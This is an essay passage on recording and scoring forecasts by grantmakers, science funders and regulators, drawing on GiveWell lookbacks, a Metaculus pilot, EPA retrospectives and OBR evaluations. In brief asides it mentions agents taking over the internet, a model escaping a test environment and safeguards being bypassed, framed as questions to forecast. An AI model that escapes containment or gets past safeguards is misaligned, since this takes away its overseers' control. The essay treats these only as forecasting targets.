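Coefficient Giving said in 2026 that its grantmakers still often record predictions, although it had closed its forecasting fund. It doesn't seem to have published new accuracy figures since 2022.

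GiveWell, which directs donations mainly to health programmes in poor countries, made 660 forecasts about its grants between 2021 and 2023. GiveWell's *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024) analyses the 198 that had results. Staff slightly overestimated the chances of likely events and slightly underestimated the chances of unlikely ones. For example, events they gave about a 17% chance happened 25% of the time.

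Some forecasts reached their deadline before anyone could check them. In January 2022, GiveWell forecast a 60% chance that by April 2023 it would estimate a water programme to be at least six to eight times as cost-effective as handing out cash, but by then it had too little new data to update the estimate.

GiveWell has since begun to review whole grants two or three years after making them. Its *What We've Learned from Our First Lookbacks* (2025) covers the first two grants in the table, and *Looking Back to Give Better* (2026) covers the third, for the same water programme.

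| Grant | Predicted | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| $17 million for payments to parents who vaccinate their children in Nigeria | 4,300 deaths prevented | 7,900 |
| $7.5 million for vitamin A in Nigeria | 2,200 deaths prevented | 450 |
| Chlorine dispensers at water points in Africa | About half of people use them | About a sixth |

The later estimates also come from models, because prevented deaths can't be counted. GiveWell corrected its vaccination review within two weeks, after finding an error that had roughly halved the programme's estimated impact.

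The water programme shows why it matters who resolves a forecast. The charity's own monitoring had suggested that far more people were using the chlorine. GiveWell became suspicious when a separate study in Kenya found much lower use, and paid for independent data collection. It now thinks the charity's data collectors didn't follow the written method, for example when choosing which households to visit.

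These reviews have affected at least one decision. GiveWell's *May 2026 Updates* (2026) reports that a review found a 2021 grant to Fortify Health for fortified flour to be far more cost-effective than predicted, and GiveWell cites this finding as the basis for giving the charity another $10 million. GiveWell might have renewed the grant anyway, but this is close to what Abramovitch asked for in the dispute over forecasting grants.

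### A trial with science proposals

Reviewers at government science agencies constantly judge whether projects will succeed, but Good Science Project notes that nobody seems to ask them for probabilities. In autumn 2023 the Federation of American Scientists, a policy group, worked with Metaculus on a pilot that tried asking experts for probabilities. *Predicting Progress* (Wu 2024) describes the pilot, in which 19 experts each reviewed one of five life-science proposals.

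Reviewers had to assume that the project would receive $50 million over five years. For each of two milestones, they estimated the probability that the team would reach it before 2031 and how highly a panel would rate its scientific and social impact in 2032. Each extra point on the ten-point impact scale meant twice as much impact.

Counting each point on the impact scale as a doubling can change which work looks more valuable. In one proposal, the first milestone had an 88% chance of success and a scientific impact score of 6.4, while the more ambitious second had a 36% chance and a score of 8.2. Multiplying each probability by the plain score makes the first look almost twice as valuable. If each point counts as a doubling, the second is worth about 1.4 times as much as the first. A funder who uses an ordinary scale may therefore favour safe projects without meaning to.

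Some reviewers complained that teams could technically reach a milestone without achieving what it was for. One pointed out that this rewards applicants for writing vague milestones. Wu therefore advises against letting applicants write milestones alone. AI safety grants could easily have the same problem, since people could disagree about whether a team had met a milestone like "develop a method for detecting deception".

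The pilot had no control group, so it can't show whether probabilities lead to better choices. The forecasts also assumed that each project would get funding by 2025, but the organisers had no money to give, and forecasts for unfunded projects can't be scored. Wu suggests that agencies add probabilities to their normal reviews without acting on them, and later compare the choices they made with those the probabilities would have favoured.

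### Checking regulators and budget forecasters

American agencies have to estimate the costs and benefits of major rules before adopting them, but they seldom check the estimates afterwards. *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation* (Morgenstern, 2018) brought together nine studies that made 34 such checks on 24 rules. The agencies had a slight tendency to overestimate both costs and benefits.

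Some individual errors were much larger. Paper mills cut their chloroform emissions almost exactly as predicted, but cut some other pollutants by only half the predicted amount. The price of credits under a biofuel rule, which is an upper limit on the rule's cost, was at times up to 1,400% above the official cost estimate.

A rule meant to prevent Salmonella in eggs had no detectable effect. The researcher compared illnesses from the egg-borne type with those from types common in poultry but not in eggs, because the number of illnesses could have changed without the rule. Any check on a forecast of a policy's effect needs a comparison like this. Checking only whether the predicted outcome happened would test a conditional forecast (what will happen if the policy is adopted), not a causal one (what the policy will change).

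*A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, 2021) covers studies of 13 Environmental Protection Agency rules. For nearly 70% of the rules, companies complied in ways that differed substantially from what the agency had expected. AI developers could also comply with rules in unexpected ways, for example by distilling a large model into one that stays below a compute threshold.

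Every administration since President Carter's has urged agencies to review old rules, but few reviews measure actual costs and benefits. In the Resources interview *The Real Costs and Benefits of Federal Regulations*, Morgenstern said that agencies have no routine way to collect this information and little incentive to do so. Fraas and colleagues recommend deciding what to measure, and how, when the rule is adopted. The American states that have scheduled reviews of their AI laws could still make these decisions before much evidence is lost.

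British law requires the Office for Budget Responsibility, which produces the government's official economic forecasts, to assess their accuracy at least once a year. Its *Forecast evaluation report* (2026) compares actual government borrowing in 2024–25, £152 billion, with the £87 billion it had forecast a year ahead.

The report attributes the £65 billion difference partly to inflation and interest rates staying higher than expected, and partly to the government deciding to spend more after the forecast, which had assumed no change in policy. The office also identifies errors in its forecasting, and it has changed how it models the effect of energy prices on inflation. A forecast for an AI law should likewise state what it assumes about enforcement, so that a reviewer can tell whether the forecast was bad or the government changed.

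### Predictions about AI that could be scored

Public statements about AI vary in how easy they are to check. The European Commission described the developers above its compute threshold as a handful of companies, which is hard to call wrong because "a handful" is not a specific number. Amodei feared that a swarm of agents could take over the internet within six to twelve months, but he gave no probability, so if it doesn't happen he can fairly reply that he only thought it possible. Anthropic's statement that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research was precise enough for METR to examine, but it described the present and was not a forecast.

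California could use its quarterly summaries of companies' risk assessments to collect forecasts and score them against what happens. The state could ask each large developer for the probability of several smaller events in the next three months, such as a model escaping a test environment or someone bypassing a particular safeguard. Within two years it would have eight rounds of answers from each company. The summaries are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether any company already includes such predictions.

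### Objections to keeping score

One objection is that funders make too few predictions to learn from. A well-calibrated forecaster who makes ten predictions at 80% has about a 12% chance of getting six or fewer right. With 50 predictions, the chance of getting 30 or fewer right is about one in a thousand. Open Philanthropy's write-ups contained three to eight predictions each, so one person might need ten grants to build a useful record.

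The most important outcomes also take the longest to check. A funder can quickly learn whether a group hired its researchers, but not whether the researchers made AI safer. Only 13% of Open Philanthropy's predictions looked four or more years ahead. The foundation had also paid for 111 forecasts of AI progress in 2019, and by June 2023 it could check 69 of them (Prieto, 2023, *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*). Muehlhauser (2019) found in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* that older long-range forecasts are often too vague to judge.

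Staff can also improve their scores by choosing easy questions. Open Philanthropy's longer-range predictions were about as accurate as its short-range ones, probably because staff avoided long-range questions that looked hard. Staff usually scored their own predictions, and some predictions were about their own choices, such as whether they would want to renew a grant. An investigator who wants a grant approved has a reason to predict a 95% chance of success instead of 75%. Having someone else score the predictions and comparing each one with past success rates would help with most of these problems.

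A decision can be right even when the forecast behind it was wrong. GiveWell's forecast for the vaccination programme was too low by nearly half, but funding it was the right choice. The estimate had been close to the minimum GiveWell required. If GiveWell had turned the programme down, it would probably never have discovered its mistake, because it reviews only the grants it makes. A funder may also be right to back a project with a 30% chance of success if success would be valuable enough. If managers punish staff for every failure, staff will stop proposing such projects.

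Many people also don't want anyone to measure their forecasts. In Cato Unbound's *Who Cares About Forecast Accuracy?*, Robin Hanson argues that managers need to look impressive and keep a coalition behind their projects, and that a record of doubts threatens both. When he offered companies internal prediction markets, most didn't dispute that the forecasts would be cheap and more accurate, but still weren't interested. Because he was trying to sell the markets, he may have underrated other reasons for refusing.

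The experience of the Office for Budget Responsibility gives his explanation some support. The day after the office published its review, a GB News article, Sledge's *Rachel Reeves under pressure as UK borrowing £60BILLION higher than first thought* (2026), called the gap a "blunder" in its headline. An agency with no legal duty to publish its errors might reasonably decide not to.

### Whether it is worth the trouble

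Recording predictions takes little time. At five minutes each, Open Philanthropy's 2,850 predictions would have taken one person about six weeks. The foundation made about one prediction for every $1 million it granted, so those six weeks would have covered nearly $3 billion of grants. Scoring takes longer, especially when someone independent has to collect the evidence, but a funder can reserve that work for its largest or most doubtful grants.

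Recording and checking forecasts can be very useful even if forecasting skill never improves. Suppose a grant is worth making only if its chance of success is above 70%, and the investigator estimates it at 95%. If the investigator's recorded 95% forecasts have come true about 60% of the time, the foundation should reject the grant or ask for better evidence, even if it has learned nothing new about the project.

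The long-term effects of AI grants may stay unknown for decades, so a record of near-term predictions may be the only regular check a funder gets. That record would be more informative if funders also published how many of their predictions nobody had scored.
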